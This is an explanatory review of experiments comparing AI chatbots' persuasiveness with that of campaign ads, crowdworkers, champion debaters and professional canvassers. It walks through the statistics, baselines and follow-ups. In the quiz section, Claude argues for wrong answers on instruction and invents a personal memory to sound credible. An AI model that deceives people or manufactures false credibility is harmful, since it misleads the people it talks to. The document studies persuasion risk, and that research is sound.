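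The ads may not have been strong examples, even though they came from real campaigns with good reason to want them to work. Chen and colleagues cite research in which political practitioners were poor at predicting which messages would persuade the public.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that a campaign would have to spend $48 to $74 to win over one voter with chatbots, and $100 with video ads. These figures depend heavily on an assumption that favours the chatbots. The team assumed that a chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, but that an ad would keep only 1% of its effect. That was the lowest guess among the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they surveyed, and the median was 14%. They assumed an ad costs about 5 cents per view. If it kept 14% of its 5 pp long-term effect, it would win over 0.7% of viewers, for about $7 each. The team acknowledges that it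 may have overstated how well chatbots would work outside the experiment.

After the earlier tie, newer models outperformed human material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2025 with four of these models. On immigration, a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 pp, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3 pp on average. The weakest of the four, xAI's Grok 4, raised it by 18.8 pp.

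The three researchers credit the models' growing general ability. This is plausible, but the conversations had also changed. In the earlier experiment with campaign ads, the chatbot typically wrote 281 words, and the newer chatbots wrote 614. The earlier prompts told the chatbot to build rapport and use simple language. The new ones either gave no advice on how to persuade or asked for arguments based on information. Because the team did not test an older model under the new conditions, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better models.

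The difference in length also affects what the result shows. A speaker gets through about 150 words in a 60-second ad. The chatbot wrote about four times as many and could tailor them to the persuadee's replies. The comparison is fair for a campaign choosing between the ad and the chatbot, but it is a poor test of human ability, because a person given the same time to talk with the persuadee might have done much better than the video.

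### Effects borrowed from earlier research

Some researchers show participants no human material and instead use the effect of an ad from an earlier study as the human baseline. The best-known example is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025. The team randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to chat with an AI that argued for a particular candidate. In an updated version of their 2024 survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues note that the conversations changed voters' preferences and that part of the effect lasted more than a month.

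The random assignment makes this good evidence that AI can shift voters. The evidence that AI does so better than advertising is weaker because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the figures for ads came from earlier experiments with other participants and settings. In the notation *E*(persuader, audience, conditions, outcome), a borrowed baseline can change all four entries at once. Voters may have firmer opinions about one candidate than another, or about the same candidate later in the campaign. Earlier researchers may have given participants different information beforehand or asked them a different question afterwards. In the *Nature* experiments, according to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. These differences could make the AI's advantage look too large or too small, by an unknown amount.

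An effect borrowed from an earlier experiment can depend heavily on adjustments. In their August 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues planned to show an ad against raising the minimum wage as well as the immigration video, but the software displayed a blank page instead of the ad. They therefore used the effect of such an ad from their *Framework* experiments, which was 9.7 pp. To allow for differences between the two groups of persuadees, they gave more weight to earlier participants who resembled the new ones, which reduced the ad's effect to 5.9 pp. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 pp, so the adjustment roughly doubled their lead over the ad, from 3.9 to 7.7 pp.

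This was a nearly ideal case for borrowing, with largely the same researchers, the same recruitment platform and a nearly identical survey. The two groups also differed only slightly on the ten characteristics compared. Yet the size of the AI's advantage depended on the adjustment, which can correct only for recorded characteristics. The standard error also halved, from 1.6 to 0.8 pp, although reweighting normally makes an estimate less precise. The adjusted figure therefore deserves some caution.

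Borrowing a human baseline from another experiment can even reverse a ranking. When the team tested Grok 4 and the video from August in the same experiment, Grok 4 was more persuasive by about 5 pp. In November 2025, the team ran another experiment with Grok 4 and three newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, but without any human material. The chatbots always argued against the persuadee's initial opinion. Grok 4's average effect on immigration was 12.0 pp in this experiment, so comparing it with the video's 13.5 pp would wrongly rank the video higher.

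Chen and colleagues conclude that all seven models they tested outperform campaign ads. Only four of the seven were compared with human material in the same experiment, and only on immigration. The conclusion is a reasonable guess for the other three, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, because related older models had outperformed the campaign video.

### What a pooled average can show

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines 12 estimates into one average. The estimates come from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of humans or human-made material. On average, there was almost no difference (*g* = 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093).

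Hedges' *g* puts results from different scales into a common unit. For each study, one calculates

*g* = (average result with AI − average result with humans) / standard deviation of the results

and then applies a small correction for small samples. A positive *g* means that AI did better. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a *g* of 0.02 is half a point, and the confidence interval runs from about 1 point in the humans' favour to about 2 points in the AI's.

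The estimates disagreed more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues measured this with *I*², the share of the variation between estimates that reflects real differences between studies and not sampling error. It is

*I*² = τ² / (τ² + *v*)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects and *v* is the typical variance from sampling. Their *I*² of 76% means that real differences contributed about three times as much variation as chance did.

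*I*² is a proportion, so it doesn't show how far apart the true effects are, but the width of the confidence interval allows a rough estimate. If all 12 estimates had equal weight, the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.11. About 95% of similar studies would then have a true *g* between roughly −0.2 and 0.25. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that range runs from a human lead of 5 points to an AI lead of 6. Either humans or AI could therefore be clearly more persuasive in a particular study, even with an average effect near zero.

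The human baselines in the pooled studies varied widely. They included the teacher's video and campaign ads of the *Framework* paper, along with opponents in live quiz and debate experiments. Noels and colleagues describe two more studies, one comparing GPT-3's messages with official vaccination messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the other comparing its articles with real propaganda. Among people who read the human propaganda, 47.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 46.4% for GPT-3's best version. The studies also measured different outcomes. The vaccination study, for instance, measured only how effective people thought the messages were.

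With such a mixture, the average depends on which opponents researchers chose. Suppose an AI beats amateurs by 0.2 and loses to professionals by 0.2. Six studies of each kind would give an average of zero, while nine with amateurs and three with professionals would give 0.1, even though the AI is equally persuasive in both cases. The pooled *g* is good evidence against the claim that AI had beaten every kind of human baseline by early 2025, but it can't show whether AI met the average-person standard or the expert standard.

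A meta-analysis could separate these questions by recording how skilled the human persuaders were. Hölbling and colleagues list ten features they coded for each comparison, including the AI model, the subject, the length of the text and the measure of persuasion. None describes the human persuaders' skill, their incentives or how the researchers selected their work. One feature is the conversation's format, but the *Framework* experiments count as interactive even though the human side was a video.

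This omission makes it hard to interpret Hölbling and colleagues' explanation of why the studies disagree. Their statistical model, based on the type of AI, the format and the subject, accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. It estimated Claude to be 0.24 less persuasive than GPT-4. But two of the three estimates for Claude come from the *Framework* paper, which compared it with professional ads and a video chosen for its large effect, while two of the four for GPT-4 come from debates against crowdworkers. Claude may have looked weaker because its opponents were stronger. The model also ranked GPT-3 above the more advanced GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that, with so few studies, the model may partly be fitting noise.

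Other reviews also leave open which humans the AI was compared with. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments on AI in roles such as virtual assistants and robot journalists, and found no overall difference either. Noels and colleagues classify studies by whether the AI was superhuman, on par or inferior, and conclude that it was often human-level or even superhuman. Their summary table uses "superhuman" both for AI that beat amateurs and for AI that beat experts.

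The pooled result was also out of date when it appeared. Hölbling and colleagues published it in December 2025, but their search for studies ended on 22 May, so the newest model covered is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It includes neither the August 2025 immigration experiment nor the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers. Even among the seven studies, the earliest tended to favour humans and the later ones raised the average to zero. Better models may explain the trend, but the later studies also used conversations more often than single messages.

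## Live conversations against members of the public

Researchers can have persuadees chat live by text with either an AI or a human, which gives both persuaders the same chance to reply. The human is usually a crowdworker recruited through a platform such as Prolific.

Studies of live conversations use crowdworkers mostly for practical reasons. A live chat needs two people online at the same time, which is easier to arrange with a large pool. In the debate experiment behind the 2025 headlines, software paired up whoever was ready every five minutes. Crowdworkers are also cheap. That experiment paid its 900 participants $3.15 each, for a total of less than $3,000 before platform fees. Researchers can also draw both persuaders and persuadees from the same pool and assign the roles at random. The human baseline is then a fair sample of the pool, although people who answer surveys for money are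 not a cross-section of the public.

The main objection is that crowdworkers who earn the same fee for a lazy argument as for a good one have little reason to try, while a language model produces a full set of arguments every time. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) warn in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that unmotivated human participants may inflate the AI's apparent superiority. They paid their human persuaders a bonus for success, which the debate experiment had not done.

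### GPT-4 in timed debates

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants first rated a proposition from 1 to 5, for example that students should have to wear school uniforms. The software then assigned them a side to defend, regardless of what they believed, and an opponent who defended the other side. The researchers told them to be as persuasive as possible. Participants had four minutes for an opening statement and three minutes each for a rebuttal and a conclusion, and then rated the proposition again.

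Some features of the experiment's design helped the humans. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left out topics that need data or research, such as the causes of climate change (*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, 2024, an early working paper on the experiment). Most people can argue about school uniforms from experience, so a model's knowledge probably helps it less there. GPT-4 also had to keep to one or two sentences per stage, and the humans wrote more.

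In half of the debates, the opponent received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who did not have this information.

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement (95% confidence interval) | Share of comparisons won, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) | 64% |
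| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) | 55% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) | 46% |
| Human without it (baseline) | – | 50% |

Only the first result is statistically significant. "Agreement" means agreement with the opponent's side. The statistical model estimates the odds that a participant ends above each cut-off on the five-point scale, adjusting for where the participant started.

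The paper's figure of 64.4%, for GPT-4 with personal information, sounds like a count of debates won, but it follows from the odds. It compares participants in separate debates, one who faced GPT-4 and one who faced a human. Suppose that a third of those who face a human end up leaning towards their opponent's side, which makes the odds 0.5. This starting figure is invented. With GPT-4 the odds are 81.2% higher, at 0.5 × 1.812 = 0.906, which is a probability of 47.5%. If one participant is drawn at random from each group, there are three possible results:

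- Only the participant who faced GPT-4 leans towards the opponent's side: 0.475 × 0.667 = 31.7%.
- Only the participant who faced a human does: 0.333 × 0.525 = 17.5%.
- Both do or neither does: 50.8%.

Excluding ties, GPT-4's share is 31.7 / (31.7 + 17.5), or 64.4%. In this example, GPT-4 comes out ahead in about a third of all comparisons, and about half of all comparisons are ties. A different starting figure would change the number of ties but not the 64.4%.

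Open Forum's *ChatGPT me up* reported that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive" than humans, which sounds like a claim about how far opinions moved. The paper estimates that distance in a simpler analysis. Participants who faced GPT-4 with their personal information moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent than those who faced a human (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.60). That is 9% of the length of the 1-to-5 scale.

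The human opponents were also easy to beat, because on average they didn't persuade. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, participants tended to move away from their opponent and towards the side they had been told to defend. Weak arguments may not be the reason, since defending a position can harden people's opinions and every participant was defending a side. The experiment had no neutral chat to measure how much of the movement came from this effect.

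Human opponents might also have argued badly because they didn't believe what they were saying. When the team looked only at opponents whose assigned side matched their own opinion, GPT-4 with personal information still did better, but the estimate is very imprecise, with an increase in the odds anywhere from 6% to 367%. The team had also discarded 13 debates with empty, nonsensical or incomplete answers, so the most careless participants don't explain the result.

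For more than a year, the paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in September, in *Author Correction*, because of a calculation error. The information raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now advise caution in attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation.

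The correction exposes a weakness in the headline comparison, which replaces a human with GPT-4 and also gives GPT-4 information that the human didn't have. When neither had the information, GPT-4's lead was small enough to be due to chance. When both had it, the estimates imply that GPT-4 roughly doubled the odds (1.812 / 0.843 = 2.15), but the humans got no extra time to read the information and work out how to use it.

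PsyPost's headline quoted the lead author, Francesco Salvi, as saying that superhuman persuasiveness is "already a reality". Salvi also told Dolan that the 64% was "a landslide". The experiment can't support such a general claim. Its human baseline was the average crowdworker, who wrote anonymously for a flat fee and had ten minutes to defend a randomly assigned side. On the topics people felt most strongly about, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant, even when it had personal information. The paper calls for tests against competitive debaters and political campaigners. In the same interview, Salvi said it was an open question whether the AI could match people in ordinary online arguments.

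### A quiz with bonuses on both sides

Forty researchers, including Schoenegger and Salvi, ran the next large comparison in February 2025. They recruited 1,242 Americans and randomly assigned them to be quiz takers or persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some quiz takers worked alone. The rest spent two to three minutes on each question chatting with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

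Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others paired a true answer with an invented one, such as whether New Zealand or "New Tasmania" lies southeast of Australia. A third group asked for forecasts, such as the temperature in New York two weeks later. Persuaders saw the correct answers, or recent trends for the forecasts.

Every participant earned £5. The 50 most persuasive humans and the 75 most accurate quiz takers each received another £10, so quiz takers had a reason to question what persuaders wrote. Schoenegger and colleagues measured compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader argued for.

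| Persuader's task | Compliance with Claude | Compliance with humans | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | +7.6 pp (4.7 to 10.6) |
| Argue for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | +3.5 pp (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Argue for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | +10.3 pp (5.9 to 14.8) |

These percentages include quiz takers who would have picked the desired answer without any persuasion. Each question had two answers and the one to push was chosen at random, so a quiz taker who ignored the persuader would pick it half the time on average. Measured from 50%, Claude raised compliance by about 17.5 percentage points and the humans by about 9.9, which makes Claude's effect about 1.8 times as large. Unlike the opponents in the debates, the humans here did persuade people.

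Persuasion also had a substantial effect on accuracy. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4%, and when it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell to 55.1%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%.

Claude's lead was larger when the task was to mislead. Part of the reason may be a ceiling effect, since many quiz takers already knew the right answer and truthful persuaders had few answers left to correct. People may also be more reluctant than Claude to lie, or worse at it. Claude's instructions described the exercise as a game with a consenting partner and encouraged it to make things up. Some humans also invented details. One insisted that Darwin had sailed on the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude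 said Darwin had sailed on HMS Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a history class.

A follow-up with 559 new participants replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. It had no human persuaders, so the comparison uses those from the first experiment and only the two types of question that both experiments included. DeepSeek achieved 34.7% compliance when arguing for the wrong answer, compared with 28.2% for the humans. For the right answer, the figures were 91.9% and 89.8%, and the team found no clear advantage for DeepSeek.

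The title of an earlier version of the paper stated without qualification that language models are more persuasive than incentivised humans. The current title includes "When" and "Why", which fits the mixed results better. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models persuaded people by sounding more certain than the humans, who used hedging words such as "maybe" and "probably" about 40% more often.

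### An advantage that shrank during the quiz

Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. At the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than with humans. Compliance with Claude then fell by about one point per question while compliance with humans stayed level, leaving a gap of about four points at the tenth. The overall figure of 7.6 points therefore depends partly on the length of the quiz. At the same rate of decline, the gap would have closed at around the fourteenth question, but nobody ran a quiz that long.

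Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the novelty wore off or that quiz takers began to notice patterns in the AI's messages. The models did repeat themselves more than humans did. The team used another AI to count repetitive phrases, which averaged 5.3 in Claude's side of a conversation and 3.1 in a human's. Claude may also have lost credibility by arguing confidently for answers that quiz takers knew were false.

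Believing that the partner was an AI seems a less likely cause. About 91% of Claude's partners identified it as an AI, but so did 51% of the people who were talking to a human. These mistaken quiz takers complied about as often as the others, though the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence.

The decline is a reason for caution about experiments that measure a single encounter, such as the GPT-4 experiment, in which each participant had only one debate. If opinions follow the same pattern, such experiments measure the AI's advantage when it is largest.

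The results may also depend on how willing the targets are to cooperate. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders on two kinds of target, a strictly rational computer program and people. Both did better with people, who could volunteer information about what they knew and wanted, but o3 improved more. Paid participants who chat willingly with a stranger may therefore make an AI look more persuasive than a guarded audience would.

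### Motivation is not skill

A test of the average-person standard should use untrained opponents, because the average person has no training in persuasion. The opponents also need to make an effort, since the question is what people can do when they try. A bonus can therefore improve such a test, but it can't make it a test of the expert standard.

The quiz had no group of human persuaders who worked without a bonus, so how much the bonus raised effort is unknown. Schoenegger and colleagues report that participants regarded the £10 bonus as a significant sum, and it was twice their basic fee. But about 350 persuaders competed for 50 prizes, so the average persuader could expect only about £1.40 extra, and anyone who doubted they would finish in the top seventh could expect less. The humans' messages averaged 13 words, compared with 29 for the AI's. One persuader argued only that New Zealand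 "sounds better" and replied "very" when the quiz taker asked how confident they were.

Even a determined persuader had little chance to improve, because persuaders got no training or preparation, saw the questions one at a time, and were banned from searching the web. A persuader who knew the correct answer could still lack the details that make it convincing. Claude, arguing that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream*, described the distorted face against an orange sky and mentioned an auction price of about 120 million. A human persuader with the same task said that Munch had painted it, but admitted not knowing the alternative, "The Ballet of the Swan", when the quiz taker asked who had painted it. Claude correctly told its own partner that no such painting exists.

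A larger prize would not have helped that persuader much, but an hour of preparation might have. To separate the effects of incentives and ability, researchers would have to vary the bonus among people of similar ability, and vary training or ability while keeping the bonus the same, neither of which the quiz did. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, crowdworkers were less persuasive than AI. They could earn a similar £10 bonus for finishing in the top tenth, but the team also recruited people with proven skill.

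## Live conversations against champion debaters and professional canvassers

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published the first version of their study as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Some summaries dropped the word "expert". For example, Clark wrote in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462* that AI "can decisively out-persuade humans". The team revised the paper in November and retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The new title limits the claim to what the experiments tested, since every persuader, human or AI, had to type.

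Kobi Hackenburg, the lead author, called the contest "the test that claims of superhuman persuasion had always lacked" in an interview for a science award, Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* (2026). This is fair for live persuasion, since earlier live experiments had used crowdworkers, and the political consultants previously compared with AI had only written short messages.

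### How the contest worked

The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. The first three measured attitudes and the fourth measured donations. The team preregistered all four, publishing its planned analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the most striking one.

In the attitude experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age, banning social media for under-16s or returning objects like the Parthenon Marbles. Each proposal included its main drawback, so persuaders couldn't succeed just by leaving it out. The monarchy proposal, for example, mentioned the cost to taxpayers and the unelected head of state.

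Human persuaders were online during the same four-hour windows as the AIs, and software randomly matched each arriving persuadee with a human or an AI. Conversations lasted up to ten turns, with a median of seven, and persuadees could end them after the second turn. Persuadees could return for up to five conversations on different issues, so there were nearly three times as many conversations as persuadees.

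The AI persuaders in the four experiments were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the attitude experiments, the team told every model to persuade with information, the strategy that had worked best in its earlier research. The AI's effect is an average over several models, including GPT-4o, which was already old when the experiments began. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, so the average understates what the best available AI could do.

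To estimate the effects, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model that treats a persuadee's final attitude as a sum. In simplified form, it is

final attitude = starting attitude + issue + persuader's group + number of earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual persuadee + chance

The control condition is the reference point for "persuader's group", so, for example, the term for debaters measures their persuasive effect relative to that condition. The model includes an "issue" term because some experts could choose what to argue about, and a group that picked easy issues would otherwise look more persuasive than it was.

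The "individual persuader" term keeps the model from treating a thousand conversations by the same few people as a thousand independent tests of a profession. Suppose, as a made-up example, that canvassers' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The average for a sample of 19 canvassers would then typically differ from the profession's true average by 2/√19, or about 0.5 points, however many conversations each canvasser had.

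Between 3.5% and 5% of matched persuadees dropped out before giving a final answer, and in the first two experiments fewer dropped out of conversations with AI than with humans. This could have biased the comparison if stubborn people were more likely to stay with one kind of persuader. The team accounted for this possibility with Lee bounds, a worst-case calculation that equalises the dropout rates by removing people from the group with fewer dropouts. It removes the people whose absence lowers that group's result the most. The AI's lead stayed above zero even then.

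### Four human baselines

The weakest human group, the random laypeople, consisted of Prolific members whom the team had not selected for skill.

The selected laypeople came from the same kind of pool, but the team chose them through a four-round online persuasion tournament, recruiting roughly the top tenth of 1,154 contestants. Tournament scores partly reflect luck, since a contestant who happens to meet several open-minded persuadees will score well, so the team measured the recruits' effect again in new conversations.

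According to *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, an essay by a former competitive debater, the 56 elite debaters included four world champions and eleven continental champions.

The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the list of issues seven days in advance.

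All three expert groups competed for prizes that included £1,000 bonuses. Experts also had a choice of issues, time for research and hours of structured live practice. This addresses much of the complaint about earlier studies, in which human persuaders had little reason to try and no time to prepare.

| Human group | Selection | Incentive | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
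| Random laypeople | None for skill | £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | About the top tenth of a 1,154-person tournament | Prizes including £1,000 bonuses | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | Record in competitive debating | Prizes including £1,000 bonuses | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | Work for a fundraising firm | £140 an hour and prizes including £1,000 bonuses | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

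The AI's lead fell from 8.2 pp over random laypeople to 4.6 pp over debaters, a drop of 44%. The AI's own effect was about 13 pp in every row, so its lead shrank because the human persuaders were better.

The debaters were 3.6 pp more persuasive than the random laypeople, so an AI that led those laypeople by 2 or 3 pp would have lost to the debaters. A small lead over crowdworkers in the earlier studies is therefore weak evidence that an AI could beat more skilled persuaders. The 2026 models beat the debaters because they led ordinary people by more than 3.6 pp.

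The table doesn't show which advantage helped the experts most. The selected laypeople outperformed the random ones by 2.5 pp, but they had larger prizes and more preparation as well as a record of success. To measure how much of that gap came from talent, the team would have had to give unselected laypeople the same prizes and preparation.

The order of the three expert groups is also uncertain. The essay on competitive debating says the results seem to vindicate debaters, who had the largest effect of any human group before coaching. But their effect was only 1.1 pp larger than that of the selected laypeople, and the canvassers took part in a separate experiment with newer AI models. The AI's lead over each group is much larger than these differences. Its lead over the canvassers has a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 7.5 pp. Coaching the debaters in the second experiment reduced the AI's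 lead but did not eliminate it.

### Whether any individual matched the AI

A few debaters could still be more persuasive than the AI even if it outperforms the average debater, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each individual persuader. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 pp, compared with 13.9 pp for the AI in the same analysis.

These figures are not simple averages of each person's results, which would be misleading with so few conversations per person. The team aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, or around 18 for each of the 56 debaters. As a hypothetical example, suppose the result of a single conversation varies by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points on the attitude scale. The average of 18 conversations would then have a standard error of 20/√18, or about 4.7 pp.

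If 318 persuaders all had the same true effect of 8 pp, their measured averages would still differ by chance, and the highest would probably exceed 20 pp. Anyone who looked only at the highest averages would conclude that some people are far more persuasive than AI, even though all 318 are equally persuasive and less persuasive than AI.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each person's average towards the average of the group. It moves an estimate further when it rests on fewer conversations. For a person with *n* conversations, the formula is

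shrunken estimate = group average + *w* × (own average − group average)

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *σ*²/*n*)

where *s* is the between-persuader spread and *σ* is the standard deviation of single conversations. The weight *w* is the share of the variation between people's averages that reflects real differences in skill.

1. Take a group average of 8 pp, a spread of 2 pp and a debater who averaged 20 pp over 18 conversations.
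2. The variance from chance is 20²/18, or about 22, and the variance from skill is 2², or 4.
3. The weight is therefore 4/(4 + 22), or about 0.15.
4. The shrunken estimate is 8 + 0.15 × (20 − 8), or about 9.8 pp.

If the same debater had averaged 20 pp over 200 conversations, the weight would be 0.67 and the estimate 16 pp, because a high average over many conversations is less likely to be luck.

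Shrinkage gives the best guess about each person, but it can hide someone who is exceptionally persuasive. In the example, a debater whose true effect was 20 pp would also get an estimate of around 9.8 pp after 18 conversations, well below the AI's. The method might therefore have missed such a person, which makes it less impressive that no shrunken estimate exceeded the AI's.

The team also tested, without shrinkage, whether each person's own results were significantly better than the AI's, and 3 of the 318 were. The test has a 5% false-positive rate, so about 16 people would have passed by chance if all 318 had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. Most were clearly less persuasive, so the expected number was lower still. Three is about what we would expect if nobody was truly better than the AI.

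This check makes it unlikely that a large share of the experts could beat the AI, but it can't rule out a few. With the invented figures above, a debater who was truly 4 pp better than the AI would pass the test only about one time in five. To find out whether a particular person is better, the team could invite the three who passed, and anyone else near the top, to hold a few hundred more conversations each.

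The evidence suggests that the AI met the best-person standard for the people in the sample, though the study may have missed an exception. Extending this conclusion to everybody else is riskier. Even if the team had measured the 56 debaters perfectly and found none better than the AI, up to about 5% of similar debaters could still be better, because a sample of 56 would miss them all about 5% of the time. The people Linch names as the peak of human persuasion, such as Bill Clinton, are rarer than one in 20. The analysis also doesn't test the best-suited variant of the standard.

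### Raising money for Save the Children

The canvassers first competed with AI on public policy, which is outside their usual work. For the final experiment, the researchers chose a cause that the canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, knew well. Its canvassing team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

Eighteen of the firm's canvassers took part, again for £140 an hour and a chance at the prizes. They were compared with Claude Opus 4.6, which the team instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Each persuadee had one conversation (median length ten minutes) and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Relative to the control condition, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

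The ratio of "more than three" is unstable because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect is wide, from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Part of that uncertainty comes from the control group, where an error changes the ratio of the two effects but not the difference between them. If the control group happened to donate 3 pence more than such a group normally would, the true effects would be 24.3 pence for the AI and 9.6 pence for the canvassers, a ratio of 2.5. If it donated 3 pence less than normal, they would be 18.3 and 3.6 pence, a ratio of 5.1. An error of 3 pence in the control group is well within the range consistent with the data.

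The difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is 14.7 pence in all of these cases, because the control group cancels out in the subtraction. This also makes the confidence interval for the difference, 11.3 to 18.1 pence, narrower than the one for the canvassers' own effect. The interval is far from zero, so the AI clearly raised more money than the canvassers did, whichever ratio is used.

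The first version of the paper estimated effects of 17.2 and 6.4 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence, and described this as "nearly 3x", a phrase that Clark and Linch both quote. The revision increased the difference by more than a third, which shows that statistical choices can affect even the more stable measure, although the AI was well ahead in both versions.

The first version also split the AI's advantage into two parts. The share of persuadees who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. The first difference compares randomly assigned groups. The second is harder to interpret because the people who gave after talking to the AI may differ from those who gave after talking to a canvasser.

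Donations of real money are more persuasive evidence than ratings on a scale, which people can change without giving anything up. But the study gave the persuadees the £1, and they could lose no more than that. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of £36.50 each of their own money. Experienced fundraisers may be good at overcoming people's reluctance to give that much, but that skill is hardly needed when people are deciding about spare pence. This is the best argument for Linch's complaint that the study overstates its donation result.

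The experiment tested whether the AI's advantage extended from opinions to actions, and for small donations it did. A ten-minute conversation with a canvasser, at £140 an hour, cost about £23 and raised less than 7 pence, so the experiment was not a realistic model of fundraising.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the team contacted persuadees again to see how much of the change had lasted.

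| Persuader | Effect after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 15% |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp | 27% |

Most of the persuasive effect had worn off, for both the AI and the humans. The team detected no lasting effect on donations. The AI still led on attitudes, but only by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which matters little to anyone who wants to change minds permanently. The ratio of the AI's effect to the humans' effect again gives a different impression. It rose from 1.8 to nearly 5 because the human effect had almost vanished.

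With only two measurements, it is unclear whether persuadees returned to their old views within days or moved back slowly over the whole period. In the 2025 experiment with the teacher's video, a little over a third of the effect remained after five weeks for both the chatbot and the video. That would fit a fast initial decline, although the two studies differ in their issues, countries and measures. Conspiracy beliefs may behave differently, since the reduction GPT-4 achieved in 2024 was still present after two months.

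The follow-up deserves somewhat less weight than the main results. The team hadn't preregistered it, so readers have to trust that the team didn't choose the analysis after seeing the data. People who remembered a conversation fondly might also have been more willing to answer the second invitation. If that happened more with one kind of persuader, random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison.

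Still, it tests whether opinions stay changed, which a single session can't. An election campaign that uses AI in its last week may care only about the immediate effect, but a campaign to change what the public thinks about immigration or the monarchy needs the change to last. One conversation with the AI was only slightly better at this than one with a human, and neither had much lasting effect.

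### Who counts as an expert persuader

Anyone claiming that AI beats experts has to decide what the humans should be experts in. Champion debaters have won competitions and professional canvassers have years of practice, but neither group earned its reputation by chatting online with strangers about British policy.

Competitive debate resembles the experiment in some ways. As *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating* explains, debaters must defend a side they haven't chosen and develop arguments quickly, without internet access. These skills are useful in a policy conversation. But in a debate, judges confer afterwards, choose the winner and give their reasons. Debaters don't need to change their opponents' minds, and they can't ask the judges what bothers them about a proposal. In the years around the pandemic, some debaters succeeded by speaking very fast and making many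 arguments that were hard to follow.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and debaters directly, in a format closer to the debaters' own, and found a different result. It tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model that Meta released in 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five independent raters judged it without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. It scored higher than the humans on clarity and confidence, but about the same on how convincing it was.

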